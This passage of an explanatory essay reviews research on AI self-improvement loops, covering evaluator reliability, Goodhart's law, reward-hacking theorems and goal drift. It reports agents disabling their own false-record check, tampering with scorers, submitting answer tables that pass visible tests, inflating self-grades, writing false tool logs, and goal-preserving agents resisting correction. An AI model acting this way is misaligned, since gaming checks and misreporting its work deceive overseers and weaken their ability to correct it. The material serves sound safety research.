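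Zhang and colleagues checked whether the gains carried over to tests that the system had never optimised against. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's 14.2%. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% originally. With a newer language model, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the original agent. This is good evidence that the system became better at coding rather than just at one benchmark, although the gain from Polyglot to SWE-bench is small. But both benchmarks test code, so a loss in something that neither measures, such as readability, would not show up. The researchers call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient" indicators of general progress in AI.

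Even on the same tests, a higher score can mean either that a system finds solutions more easily or that it can solve tasks that were previously out of reach. Lu (2026) makes this distinction in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, which tests search procedures that repair small logic programs. A procedure that used feedback from its failed attempts needed about 10 calls to the checker on average, compared with 1,094 for one without feedback. Both could solve the same 2,187 tasks, but if each had been limited to 50 calls, the one with feedback would have looked far more capable. The experiment involved no neural network, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real systems. Lu also argues that treating a better score as a sign of better performance in deployment requires separate evidence.

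### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues also describe a score that failed to capture a much smaller goal than "better AI". The language model in their agents sometimes wrote false records of using a tool. In one example, it recorded that tests had passed when it had never run them. The researchers set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this fault. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided false records in three programming tasks, and ran the system for 150 rounds.

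One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications but still had the fault. Contrary to its instructions, it had changed its own code in a way that stopped the check from detecting false records.

The score therefore ranked an agent that had disabled the check higher than one that had partly solved the problem. A loop that used only the score would treat the perfect scorer as its best result and tend to build on it. The researchers found the trick by reading the archive's history of every code change. They had already hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible.

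Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how often agents interfere with their own scoring when nobody tells them to. They asked agents to improve machine-learning programs for credit risk, image recognition and judging the sentiment of text. The agents tried to change how their work was scored in about half of the episodes. None of these attempts succeeded when the researchers locked the evaluator by calculating the score from a clean copy that the agents could not alter. Locking the evaluator increased the typical running time by 25–31%.

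They also wrote a scripted attacker to test the worst case. It tried to get a misleadingly high score in two separate ways, by interfering with the scoring and by letting the program learn from the test data.

| Protection | Ordinary agents: episodes compromised | Scripted attacker: success at altering the scoring | Scripted attacker: success at using test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 100% |
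| Evaluator locked | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 50% figure is a poor guide to current systems. The study tested two small, older models, with about one billion and seven billion parameters, on only three tasks. It also counted any change to the scoring code as an attempt, so a clumsy edit by a weak model would count as much as a deliberate trick. The rate was 50% for both models, and the episodes were split equally between two agent designs, so one design may have changed the scoring nearly every time and the other hardly ever.

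The result for locking probably carries over better, because the protection depends on where the score is calculated rather than on how the model behaves. Still, a stronger agent might find a way around the lock that Atinafu and Cohen did not test. An investigation for METR found that the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face had spent days trying to get an evaluation's scorer to accept cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

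Locking an evaluator protects whatever it measures, but a set of tests that does not measure readability still will not measure it once locked. A laboratory that wants the score to reflect more of what people need has to choose a different evaluator, and evaluators that can assess more kinds of things tend to be less trustworthy.

### Reliability against coverage

Chen and colleagues rank the evaluators used in self-improvement by reliability, with formal proof at the top. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a self-improvement loop can run indefinitely without accepting a change that violates the stated property. Execution ranks second, and means running a program to see whether it passes its tests. It reliably shows how the program performed on those tests, but a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues also expect that people or systems will eventually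 find ways to game any fixed benchmark.

Trained judges, which are models that rate answers, rank below execution. They can be no better than their understanding of the subject. Chen and colleagues cite research in which such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they had written themselves. A model's own confidence in its work ranks last. It takes almost no effort to obtain and is the easiest to inflate.

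The goal that a new colleague should be able to understand a piece of code shows why reliability falls as coverage rises. Nobody knows how to state this goal as a theorem. A test could check that every function is short and has a comment, but it would also pass short functions with useless comments. A trained judge can read the code and assess whether it is clear, which is much closer to the original goal, but the judge may be biased toward longer explanations. The model that wrote the code can also report how confident it is that a colleague would understand it. It can report its confidence about anything, including whether a change is good for humanity, but that confidence may have little basis.

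Proofs and tests are reliable because they depend on logic or on what a computer does, not on anyone's opinion. Most human needs concern how people's lives go, which running a program can't reveal. A trained judge covers more of these needs by imitating human opinions, but it also copies some of their mistakes. Asking the same judge again doesn't solve this. Lu shows that repeating an independent check can make it more reliable, but points out that repeated agreement doesn't establish that a trained judge was right.

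There are reliable ways to study human needs, such as a year-long school trial to find out whether a tutoring system helps pupils learn. But a year is too long for a loop that tests a new version every few hours, so the tradeoff is most severe among evaluators that are quick and cheap enough to use in every round. Chen and colleagues present their ranking as a pattern in the research they surveyed, not as a measured law.

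An experiment on self-grading supports ranking a model's own confidence low. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, with each model grading its own answers and receiving the grade as its reward. If honest grading gives a model an average reward of at most *r*, where *r* is less than 1, and the model can always award itself a full 1, then inflating the grade gains it at least 1 − *r* on average. The incentive to inflate is therefore much larger when *r* is 0.2 than when it is 0.9.

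In the experiment, the models' grades for their own summaries exceeded the summaries' actual accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was about 0.20 when the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, which has a clearer right answer. Africa and Ting suggest that models are especially likely to give themselves full marks when a task is ambiguous. The reward did not cause all of the inflation, because models whose grades had no effect on their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. Larger models might behave differently. But if the pattern holds for them, self-grading would be least accurate on questions about human needs, which are usually more ambiguous than film reviews and leave a laboratory with the fewest other ways to grade answers.

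A laboratory can always get a more reliable score by replacing what it wants to know with something easier to check, such as "short functions" instead of "readable code". The score is then a reliable measure of something narrower. The laboratory can't use Chen and colleagues' ranking to judge whether this substitution was worthwhile, because the ranking compares ways of measuring a target already chosen.

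### Judging a question and finding one

Chen and colleagues divide the choice of problem, the first step of the loop, into two tasks. Direction evaluation means judging an existing research proposal, such as whether an experiment could show why a model explains its work badly. Direction generation means deciding which questions are available and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering.

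Researchers can at least test how well AI models evaluate research directions. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They removed the results and asked twelve AI models whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They then graded the answers against the conference reviewers' soundness scores.

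On average, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. Ho and colleagues then told them to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 19.9%, but approval of sound ones also fell, to 36.2%. GPT-5.4, which had been the best at rejecting unsound proposals under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the stricter ones. Claude Opus 4.6 handled the stricter instructions better, rejecting 72.2% of the unsound proposals and approving 66.4% of the sound ones.

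Suppose a loop receives 50 sound proposals and 50 unsound ones, and approves them at the average rates. With the ordinary instructions, it would approve about 46 sound and 37 unsound proposals, so roughly 45% of its experiments would be badly designed. With the strict instructions, it would approve about 18 sound and 10 unsound ones. About 35% of its experiments would still be badly designed, and it would have rejected most of the sound proposals.

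The answer key has a weakness because the reviewers had read the full papers and may have seen flaws that only the results revealed. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same information that the models received. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Newer models may do better, and a laboratory could combine a model's judgment with other checks. But a model with a perfect score on this benchmark would only be good at recognising whether an experiment can answer its question, and could still approve a sound experiment on a question that nobody needs answered.

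No comparable benchmark exists for direction generation. Chen and colleagues cite a position paper on AI scientists that warns of the McNamara fallacy, focusing on what can be measured and neglecting what is important. The danger in a self-improvement loop is that systems will mostly propose questions for which a good score already exists.

### Frame lock-in

Chen and colleagues use the term frame lock-in for a loop that keeps optimising its answer to a question that is no longer the one worth answering. Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example sets out to stop its model breaking old features when it adds new ones. After twenty rounds, the model hardly ever breaks them. Meanwhile, programmers have started leaving most of the coding to the model, and they now need help understanding the code it writes. The loop continues with the original goal because it can still raise its score from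 98% to 99%. Its tests are sound, its evaluator is locked, and each version is a little better than the last.

Systems can sometimes correct a bad score, but frame lock-in is harder to correct. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no person in the loop. Partway through, its internal score was reaching record highs while its results on an external measure stayed flat. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. But it relied on an external measure that people had chosen. If doing well on that measure had stopped being useful, both numbers could have risen together, leaving no mismatch to detect.

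There is little direct evidence for frame lock-in, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They point to AI agents that found the right answer in simulated physics experiments while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted. They also cite a study in which records of earlier failures helped research agents make progress, but sometimes kept capable agents from trying a different approach. Both cases show agents stuck in a way of thinking, but neither clearly shows a loop pursuing an outdated goal. The theoretical argument is stronger. To recognise that a goal is out of date, a system needs some standard other than the goal, and a closed loop may not have one.

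Chen and colleagues propose giving systems deliberately outdated or misspecified objectives, then scoring whether the systems notice. One measure would be whether a system abandons a line of work while its score is still rising, and whether later events show that it was right to. Another would be how much evidence it needs before changing course. They think researchers could build such a benchmark now, although someone would first have to decide which objectives count as outdated.

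## Why needs missing from the score are given up

A need can do perfectly well even if the score leaves it out. A school may have excellent music lessons although the exams cover only mathematics. To get from an incomplete score to a loss, the argument needs four premises:

1. The score leaves out something people need.
2. Raising the score and meeting the need use some of the same limited resources.
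3. The system searches hard for higher scores.
4. Nothing outside the score protects the need.

If all four conditions hold, a self-improvement loop will probably find and keep versions that score higher because they do less to meet the need. The school would be in this position if teaching time were short, the head teacher's job depended on the mathematics results, and no parent or inspector cared about music.

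The first premise is nearly certain for a goal as broad as "solve AI", because a laboratory usually gets a reliable score by measuring something narrower than what it wants. Maier and colleagues call a complete specification practically impossible. The other premises depend much more on circumstances.

### A budget of 12

Suppose a laboratory has 12 units of effort to divide among capability (*c*), human understanding of the system (*u*) and safety (*s*). The true value of the result is √*c* + √*u* + √*s*, so each extra unit spent on one of the three adds less than the unit before. The score includes only *c*. The last column of the table uses a different formula for the true value.

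| *c*, *u*, *s* | √*c* + √*u* + √*s* | Cube root of *c* × *u* × *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 5 | 5.89 | 3.68 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 8, 2, 2 | 5.66 | 3.17 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

The laboratory starts at (2, 5, 5), with too little capability. Moving effort into capability raises both the score and the true value until the split is equal, at (4, 4, 4). After that, the score keeps rising while the true value falls. By the end, the score is six times its starting level, and the true value is about 41% below where it started. Someone who saw only the score would notice nothing unusual as it passed 4, when the true value began to fall.

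A larger budget can make up for some of this, and better AI may well bring a laboratory more money and computing power. But if the whole budget goes to capability, it has to triple to 36 before the true value returns to 6. Splitting those 36 units equally would give a true value of 10.4.

With the square roots, understanding and safety are wants that people can trade away entirely, since enough capability makes up for having neither. Some needs are different, because no amount of good conversation makes up for having no food. With the cube root of *c* × *u* × *s*, all three things are essential, so if any of them is zero the total is zero, whatever the budget. People can still trade a little of an essential need, but not all of it. In the last column, for example, they gain by moving from (2, 5, 5) to (4, 4, 4). Anyone who argues that the benefits of AI will outweigh what the score leaves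 out therefore assumes that people can trade away the omitted things entirely, or that enough of each will remain.

### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's score covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person but uses up more of a limited resource. The score is the robot's only connection to what the person wants. The formula for the score never changes, the score rises with every attribute it covers, and the robot eventually gets it as high as possible.

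Their first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could raise the score by taking a little from it and adding a little to an attribute the score includes, so the state would not be final. In the budget example, the minimum is zero and the final state is (12, 0, 0).

As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, this may not be bad, because the minimum might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Loosely, any change to the world must become either impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete score then eventually pushes the value to the person below any given level, however low. Given some technical assumptions, the conditions hold when, for example, each further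 increase in an attribute adds less value for the resources it takes. The budget example has these diminishing returns, but effort cannot fall below zero, so the true value never drops below 3.46.

A system that recommends content illustrates the theorem. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the score includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As the system optimizes this score, the total value to the designers rises at first and then falls below its starting level. The same happens for every other pair of attributes, so choosing a different two would not have solved the problem.

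The theorem covers a robot that eventually reaches the best possible score, but it gives no estimate of how long that takes. A real loop may stop for lack of money or ideas long before then. The theorem also assumes that the scored and omitted attributes share a limit, which is not always true.

### Whether the score and the need compete

In AI development, safety testing competes with work on capability for a team's time and computers. But meeting a need can also raise the score. If clear code is easier for an agent to improve, a loop that rewards only improvement will tend to keep the code clear, which also helps the people who read it.

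Needs can also go unmet without any competition, because nobody works on them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the language C into a form a computer can run. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under continuous human supervision. Its developers had checked it against a standard suite of more than 900 valid programs, and it passed them all. In *SpecBench*'s tests, it still handled most valid programs correctly, but it often failed to do something the suite did not test, which was to reject invalid programs, such as one that gave three numbers to a function that takes two.

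Nothing in this case suggests that rejecting invalid programs would have made the compiler worse at translating valid ones, so adding the missing tests might fix the fault with little downside. In the budget example, adding safety to the score would lower capability, and somebody would have to decide how much capability to give up. Whether a need competes with the scored goal or is just neglected matters because the remedies differ.

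A score can also cause trouble by treating something useful as if it were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which the score attaches a small reward to a step on the way to the real goal, and the system can then earn more on average by staying at that step than by going on to the goal. Capability is such a step for anyone who wants AI in order to cure diseases. The example is artificial, so it shows that a slight error in a score can be serious, but not how often such errors are serious.

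### Goodhart's law

People usually discuss this subject as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, exam results can be a fair guide to what pupils know until teachers start drilling them for the exam.

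Several mechanisms can produce the tendency the law describes. Picking the highest of many scores partly selects for luck, as may have happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine's results on a small sample of tasks. A relation between the measure and the goal that holds in the ordinary range may fail at the extremes, as it does when *c* passes 4 in the budget example. The system may raise the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Someone who knows the measure may also game it.

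Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance when a score will stop being a good guide, and conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The budget example supports the first claim, since the scores alone (2, 3, 4, 5) don't show that 4 was the best place to stop. But people could check for that point as they go, using a held-out evaluation that the system cannot see or optimise against. This would work only for needs they had thought to test, so some limit may still be sensible for the rest.

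### When a score cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for scores that are completely safe to optimise. They call a score hackable if it ranks one way of behaving above another when the true value ranks them the other way round. Otherwise the score is unhackable, and raising it might not increase the true value but can never reduce it.

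One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic (worth 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). Roughly, leaving rooms out of the score is safe here as long as together they are worth no more than any single room it counts.

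This safety disappears if the robot can also choose how often to clean each room. The score that counts the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, can then rank a worse plan higher. Cleaning only the attic, on six days out of ten, scores an average of 0.6 a day and is worth 0.6. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on five days out of ten scores only 0.5 but is worth 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. When a system can mix its behaviours freely, a score is hackable unless it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true value does, or one of the two treats all behaviours as equally good. This holds even among behaviours that score close to the maximum. The proof covers any environment with finitely many states and actions and, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, does not require diminishing returns.

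Skalse and colleagues found that when there are only finitely many options, some unhackable score exists that is neither useless nor a copy of the true value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the options not all lie on a single line when each is plotted by how often it leads to each situation and action. If they did, a score could only rank the options in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no score could partly agree with the true value.

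Even though a self-improvement loop compares only finitely many versions, the laboratory has no useful way to check whether a score is unhackable. It would need to know how the true value ranks those versions, and if it knew that, it could use the ranking instead of the score. Each round also adds new versions that the check did not cover.

A score can be hackable without ever being hacked, because the definition counts any pair of behaviours that the score misranks, even if the system would never come across them. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. They cite an experiment in which other researchers deliberately built flawed scores for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

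### What happens when agents search longer

Before *SpecBench*, the same researchers at the company Weco AI measured how often a score rose without real improvement. Their short study *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at ICLR 2026, used agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. At each step, an agent edited a program, ran a public evaluation and chose which version to build on. The researchers also ran a more realistic evaluation that the agent could not see.

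On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The public evaluation timed each program by itself, and the hidden one measured the speed of a whole training run that used it. On 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, the agents improved methods for problems such as scheduling and packing, with a few test cases in the public evaluation and the full set in the hidden one.

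In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the public score improved but the hidden result did not. Longer searches widened the gap between the share of tasks with a better public score and the share with a real improvement, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The study's abstract describes these two figures as reward hacking rates, but the overall KernelBench rate of 73.8% is higher than both, and the study does not explain the difference. The increase is therefore more informative than the levels. Leo Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation of learned reward models in 2022.

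These rates count honest speed-ups that disappear in a full training run as well as tricks, so they don't measure cheating alone. The agents were also improving programs for particular tasks, not their own code. The argument about omitted needs predicts that something gets worse, whereas a hidden result that merely fails to improve is only wasted effort.

Zhao and colleagues report a clear case of this in *SpecBench*. They asked an agent to write a C compiler and gave it a set of visible tests. One version was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version from the same run was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the table. Deliberate exploits like this were rare, and a more common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together.

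Adding the missing combinations to the visible tests did not reliably help either. The gap between visible and hidden test results fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. The agent may have been unable to meet all the requirements at once.

It is less clear whether more capable systems make the problem worse. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller differences between visible and hidden results, though never zero. By contrast, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. They consider a weak or random system safe because doing great harm takes skill. They agree that most known reward hacking has been harmless, and argue that limiting capability by the right amount would avoid the catastrophe and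 still produce something valuable.

Both findings could be right. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* check only what the written instructions require, so a better programmer should pass more of them. Marklund and colleagues consider preferences too complex for anyone to write down. They also assume that a system optimising an arbitrary goal would leave people far worse off than they are today. That is plausible for a system with enormous power, but coding tests can't confirm it.

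### What else might protect the need

The ICLR study tried having the agents periodically review their edits and scores and judge whether they were exploiting the evaluation. Any warning went into their later prompts. The score stayed the same. The table gives the share of optimisations in which the public score rose without a real improvement.

| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
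|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, with a 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, with a 15% chance after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, with a 20% chance after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| Whenever the public score reached a new best | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench but the highest on ALE-Bench. It is hard to see why a 15% chance of review would help when 10% and 20% did not, so luck may explain part of the pattern. ALE-Bench had only 10 tasks, and its results varied a lot between runs. Self-critique may be useful in some form, but these results don't justify relying on it.

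A later experiment by the same company was more hopeful. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) spent eight days running a loop that rewrote the code around a research agent. The agent saw public scores while it worked, but the loop kept a rewrite only if it improved the agent's hidden scores. It kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites. On a separate family of tasks not used for selection, the agent's rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although no score in the loop measured reward hacking. The rate was 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

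The drop amounts to about nine of 38 test cases and comes from a single run. Still, it makes sense that the omitted quality improved, because it helped with what the loop was selecting for. An agent that chases public scores at the expense of real results will tend to do badly on hidden scores, so the loop would tend to favour agents that did this less. The final agent's prompts included a reminder to prefer solutions that would work on unseen data.

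Human understanding had no such protection in this experiment. Srikanth and colleagues report that the improved agents are complex and hard to interpret, and say they cannot tell which parts of the code matter. This is weak evidence because they did not measure how interpretability changed over the run, but it is what one would expect from a loop that rewards results but not clarity.

### Limiting the impact and updating the score

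Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing anything missing from the score, so that any rise in a suitable score is a real gain. In the budget example, a laboratory at (2, 4, 4) with two units unspent could put them into capability and reach (4, 4, 4), raising the true value from 5.41 to 6.00. At (2, 5, 5) it could do nothing, because all 12 units are in use. The remedy is also difficult to apply, since the robot must leave many unlisted attributes unchanged. Some researchers instead try to limit how much a system changes the world overall, but for a self-improving AI that might rule out many of the benefits too.

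The other remedy is to let the person give the robot a new score, or switch it off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain before the person can react. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an attribute missing from the score only to increase one that the score includes.

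With an efficient robot, the person should score whatever currently adds the most value per unit of effort. At (2, 5, 5), a little extra effort adds about 0.35 per unit in capability and 0.22 in understanding or safety, so the person should score capability at that point. At (4, 4, 4), it adds 0.25 per unit in all three, and the laboratory should stop moving effort into capability. The mistake in this example was continuing to score capability after that.

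The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with the updates. A loop that speeds up its own research makes the first condition harder to meet. The person must also be able to see the state of the world and know how much each attribute matters, which is difficult in a real loop.

Combining both remedies gives the best result in the model. The robot holds everything fixed except the attributes worth most and least at the margin, and trades one against the other. From (2, 5, 5), it might first split seven units equally between capability and understanding, which gives (3.5, 3.5, 5) and a true value of 5.98. If the person keeps choosing a new pair, the state approaches (4, 4, 4). The combination requires the assumptions of both remedies, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that each remedy is hard to put into practice.

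*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) aims for a more modest guarantee. It uses a definition under which a reasonable-looking score is hackable only if optimising it leaves people worse off than some reference behaviour. It proves, under its own assumptions, that a score repaired with feedback is not hackable in this sense. A score can meet this standard and still lose most of the achievable value. With a budget of 36, for example, putting everything into capability is worth slightly more than the original (2, 5, 5), so it would meet the standard against that baseline even though it leaves no understanding or safety.

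### When an imperfect score does no harm

Suppose "no harm" means that people end up no worse off than when the loop started. An incomplete score can meet that standard in any of these circumstances:

- The score never ranks one available version above another that is truly better. This includes cases where the omitted need is out of the system's reach, or where meeting it also raises the score.
- The loop stops soon enough. From (2, 5, 5), if understanding and safety shrink equally, the laboratory is better off than at the start until capability reaches about 6.3, well past the best point.
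- People correct the score before the loss outweighs the gain, and can undo any damage that has already happened.
- Resources grow enough to make up for the loss, and the omitted need is one that people can trade.
- A rule outside the score keeps every omitted need at an acceptable level.

The last of these is probably the most useful for essential needs. If a rule reserves three units each for understanding and safety, a loop that maximises capability ends at (6, 3, 3). This triples the score and slightly raises the true value under both formulas, from 5.89 to 5.91 with square roots and from 3.68 to 3.78 with the cube root. If the rule reserves only two units each, the loop ends at (8, 2, 2), where the true value is lower than at the start under both formulas.

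Such a rule requires less of a laboratory than a complete score does, because the laboratory only has to set a minimum for each need, not decide exactly how much of one need is worth giving up for another. But somebody still has to know that each need exists and set its minimum high enough.

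## How the goal shifts as the system changes itself

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot doesn't change, and neither does its score. A self-improvement loop replaces the system in every round, so the fortieth version may pursue something different from the first even if nobody has edited the instructions. Drift is this growing distance, over successive rounds, between what the system pursues and what people intended.

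A self-improving system can drift from its intended goal even if its score was a good measure of that goal at first. One version can pass on a habit through the data it generates to train its successor, or it can rewrite the tests used to evaluate it. Deploying a new version can change the conditions that made the score a good measure. The terms in the goal can also lose their definite meaning as the system's model of the world changes.

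There is a well-known argument, though, that a rational system would hold on to its goal through any number of changes.

### Why a rational system would keep its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that an agent can judge a change to its goal only by its current goal. By that standard, a future self with a different goal will nearly always do worse. In his example, an arsonist could alter a book-loving agent to enjoy burning books. The altered agent would destroy what the present one wants to protect, so the present one has a strong reason to prevent the alteration. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. For instance, an agent might gain by adopting a taste for revenge if others could inspect its goals and would then leave it alone.

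The Gödel machine's proof requirement is a similar safeguard. The proof must use the current definition of utility, so a rewrite that replaced the goal would normally fail.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues put the argument into mathematics and concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent judges the future by its current goal and foresees how a modification will affect its later behaviour. For example, a chess program might be able to change its goal from "win games" to "count every result as a win". If it judged the future by the goal it would have after the change, the change would look ideal. If it used its current goal but did not foresee that the change would make it stop trying to win, it would have no reason to avoid the change and might make it by accident.

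This result assumes a perfectly rational agent. Jakub Tětek and colleagues later showed that when a boundedly rational agent modifies itself, its performance can deteriorate exponentially, and it can gradually become misaligned even if it started out aligned.

More fundamentally, most current loops contain no agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe. When a laboratory trains a new version, an algorithm adjusts the weights to increase reward, and the old version does not choose the changes. When an agent rewrites its own code, the evaluator compares scores. Neither procedure checks whether the new version has the same goal as the old one. Omohundro's argument may become more relevant as systems choose more of their own changes, but it gives little reason to expect current loops to keep goals stable.

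### A preserved goal keeps its original fault

Suppose a system met both of Everitt's conditions, and its initial goal was to pass as many tests as possible, whether or not anyone could read the code. Every later version would have the same goal and be better at achieving it. Preserving a goal prevents drift but doesn't correct a goal that was misspecified from the start.

An agent that has reason to avoid changing its own goal could be harder to correct, because it has much the same reason to resist when people try to change that goal, even to fix a mistake.

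The legal scholar Peter Salib extends the preservation argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024). He argues that an AI capable of improving itself would often have good reason not to, because its successor might have different goals and more power. He applies the standard reasons for people to worry about advanced AI to an AI deciding whether to build a better one.

His main example starts with an AI whose training rewarded it for making paper clips. It learned to value bending metal, since bending was how it earned the reward. It then trains a more capable successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient than bending and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips and so earns more reward, but it would take metal away from the bending that the first AI values. The first AI can't easily prevent this by copying its goal into the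 successor, because what it learned is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

Whether such an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on which abilities it acquires first. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easier than self-improvement, and self-improvement is easier than aligning a successor. If so, an AI would understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He predicts that progress will plateau for a time around human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

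That condition matters because people currently decide whether to train the next model. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude already does much of the work of building its successors, which counts somewhat against the prediction. Salib could reply that current models' goals are not stable enough for his argument to apply.

Even if Salib is right, the pause in self-improvement would protect the AI's goals, not ours. In his example, the first AI values bending metal, while its makers wanted paper clips. If it learned to align its successors, it would pass on that value, and Salib expects that it would then improve itself without further delay. The pause could still be valuable by giving people time to correct the goal. Salib concludes only that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume, and he still favours careful regulation.

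### Traits passed on in data and transcripts

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a strange example of inheritance. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models had a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit grew across model generations, and in early testing GPT-5.5 still had an odd affinity for goblins when it worked on code.

According to Rogero's summary, OpenAI had trained a reward model, which is a model that scores outputs, to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. It happened to score outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures higher than similar outputs that didn't. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of their outputs, so a small preference that nobody had asked for became a regular pattern in later models' outputs.

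The habit did no serious harm, and the account is OpenAI's own reconstruction of its mistake, but the case shows that this kind of inheritance can happen in widely used products. OpenAI also reports that the habit developed subtly, without the collapse in test results that usually reveals a fault. People eventually noticed it because goblins are conspicuous. A slight increase in the tendency to agree with users, for example, would have been harder to notice.

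Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pick up unwanted traits from another model's output even after the data has been filtered. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain number sequence, then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. In another experiment, the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none before training.

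The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a limited version of the effect: if the two start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A self-improvement loop that repeatedly fine-tunes one base model is close to the case where the effect is strongest. But number sequences are artificial training data, and a laboratory could reduce the risk by having an unrelated model write the data.

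Traits can also persist without any change to the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao, Qihan Ren and colleagues coined the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They looked for it in agents that changed their models, memories, tools or working routines. In one test, a coding agent's rate of refusing harmful requests fell from about 99% to about 54% after it built up a memory of its own earlier work. The memory was meant to help the agent solve problems, and nobody had selected for less caution.

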